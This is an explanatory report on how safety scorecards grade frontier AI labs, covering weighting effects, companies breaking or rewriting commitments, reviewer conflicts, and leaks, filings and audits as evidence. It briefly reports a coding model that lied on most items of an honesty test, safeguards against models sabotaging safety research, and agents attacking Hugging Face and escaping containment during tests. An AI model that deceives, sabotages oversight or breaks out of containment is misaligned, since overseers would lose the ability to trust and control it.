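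SaferAI has since moved to a more detailed method. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria, adapted from other high-risk industries, to twelve companies' frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, a company got 0 percent on a criterion its framework didn't mention and 100 percent for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). No company, including Anthropic, came close to strong risk management.

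This level of detail makes omissions easy to find. A company that promises to act when a risk becomes "significant" but gives no threshold will lose points and can see exactly what to add. But a company can write a good rule and ignore it. The reviewers for the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

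Two ratings that agree may rest on the same work. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, and SaferAI also supplied it with evidence. The institute's reviewers reach their own judgements, but evidence that SaferAI missed could be missing from both ratings.

### Watching for broken and rewritten rules

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares companies' actions with their published policies and records changes to those policies. Gallagher describes the group's findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

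In August 2025, xAI published a framework with the kind of measurable limit that graders ask for. The company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. A grader who read only the framework would have given xAI credit for the limit.

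In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called this interpretation wrong but admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability, which would mean that even on its own interpretation, OpenAI can't reliably tell whether the safeguards are required.

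Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". That same month, it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then said it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects Deep Think was already running on that model. Google may have kept its promise to test the model if it ran the extra evaluations, but it gave outsiders no way to check.

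It is harder to grade a lab that rewrites its policy than one that breaks it. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to publish safety frameworks but could change their approach if they publicly explained why. Anthropic published its reasons when it replaced its promise to pause. Someone who checks only that clause could conclude that Anthropic complied, even though the new policy drops the old one's main promise.

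The Seoul commitments give trackers clearer evidence against companies that published late or incompletely. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises.

Gallagher also describes the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic published to satisfy California's SB 53 just before the law took effect. A grader who read only Anthropic's best-known policy would miss it. By Gallagher's account, the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law obliges Anthropic to follow this framework, which requires much less than the more detailed promises in its voluntary policy.

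### How the weights can decide the winner

Suppose Lab A publishes a lot but behaves rather badly, so graders give it 90 for disclosure and 40 for conduct. Suppose Lab B publishes less but behaves better, so it gets 50 for disclosure and 70 for conduct.

| Weights | Lab A | Lab B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure 50%, conduct 50% | 65 | 60 | Lab A |
| Disclosure 30%, conduct 70% | 55 | 64 | Lab B |

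The two labs tie when conduct counts for about 57 percent of the grade. A grader who prefers one lab could put it first by choosing the weights, without changing the evidence.

Giving conduct more weight helps only if graders can observe it. If Lab B publishes little, graders may find evidence for only half of its good conduct and score its conduct at 35 instead of 70. With conduct weighted at 70 percent, Lab B would then score 39.5 overall, well behind Lab A's 55.

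The weighting of the six domains in the 2026 AI Safety Index matters less for first place than for the bottom ranks, because Anthropic has the highest or joint-highest grade in every domain. Near the bottom, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms, while xAI got an F, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Without that domain, the published figures would put the three companies roughly level.

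### What the scores leave out

The 2026 grades, published in July, use evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic published its first appeal of the year for slower development a day later, so the grades cover none of the year's appeals. They also don't reflect the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had the best result for risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities and outside review, but a lab can test its models the most thoroughly and still fail to contain them during the tests. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

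The institute admits that it can't independently verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also couldn't grade spending on model-weight security, because companies rarely disclose it. One of Anthropic's stated reasons for delaying its next training run in November was to protect its weights better, so scorecards may miss some of the costliest precautions as well as some of the worst conduct.

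Research that counts towards a safety grade can also improve products. The index covers published work on helping people supervise capable models. OpenAI's CriticGPT fits that description quite well, but it could also help improve ChatGPT. A grader can't tell from a count of papers which purpose mattered more to the company, or how much computing power it gave to research with no commercial use.

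Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company that sincerely believes careful development is better than prohibition could lose credit for saying so.

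Strict graders may lower every lab's score, so the absolute grades should be treated with caution, but strictness would not necessarily favour one lab over another. A reviewer's dispute with a particular company is a greater concern because it could affect that company's grade alone. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers, runs Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI demanded private communications from people at Encode and the Midas Project. They considered this intimidation, while OpenAI said it was preserving evidence for its lawsuit against Elon Musk.

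The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, and there is no evidence that the dispute affected anyone's grades. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check. It could publish the grades without names and show how each company's score would change if it left out any one reviewer.

### Evidence that gets closer to conduct

Some of the most informative evidence about labs comes from documents and people that the labs don't fully control.

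| Evidence | Example | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | People familiar with the Superalignment team spoke to Fortune | How managers divide resources | Sources may be anonymous or have grievances |
| Filings | Anthropic's prospectus | Contracts, revenue and delays | They cover what matters to investors |
| Court records | Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Early claims are allegations, and cases are slow |
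| Audits | METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI | Whether safeguards work in practice | The lab may limit access or publication |

A leak can reveal conduct that a company would not report about itself, such as OpenAI refusing its Superalignment team's requests for chips. Filings are more reliable than leaks for facts such as the size of a contract.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians. Its complaint is one side's account and should count for little by itself, but emails or testimony that emerge later could show what OpenAI's executives knew about a danger and when.

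Audits can examine a lab's conduct before anyone is harmed, but they need a demanding standard. Gallagher points out that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its Frontier Compliance Framework because the framework is easy to satisfy. Failing would not cost much either, since the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

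In American financial reporting, an independent board writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision, so companies don't set the standards for their own audits. Gallagher suggests something similar for AI and cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their plan, the government would decide what results it wanted and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Those bodies would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors that labs choose under the White House accord, so the government would have to watch them closely.
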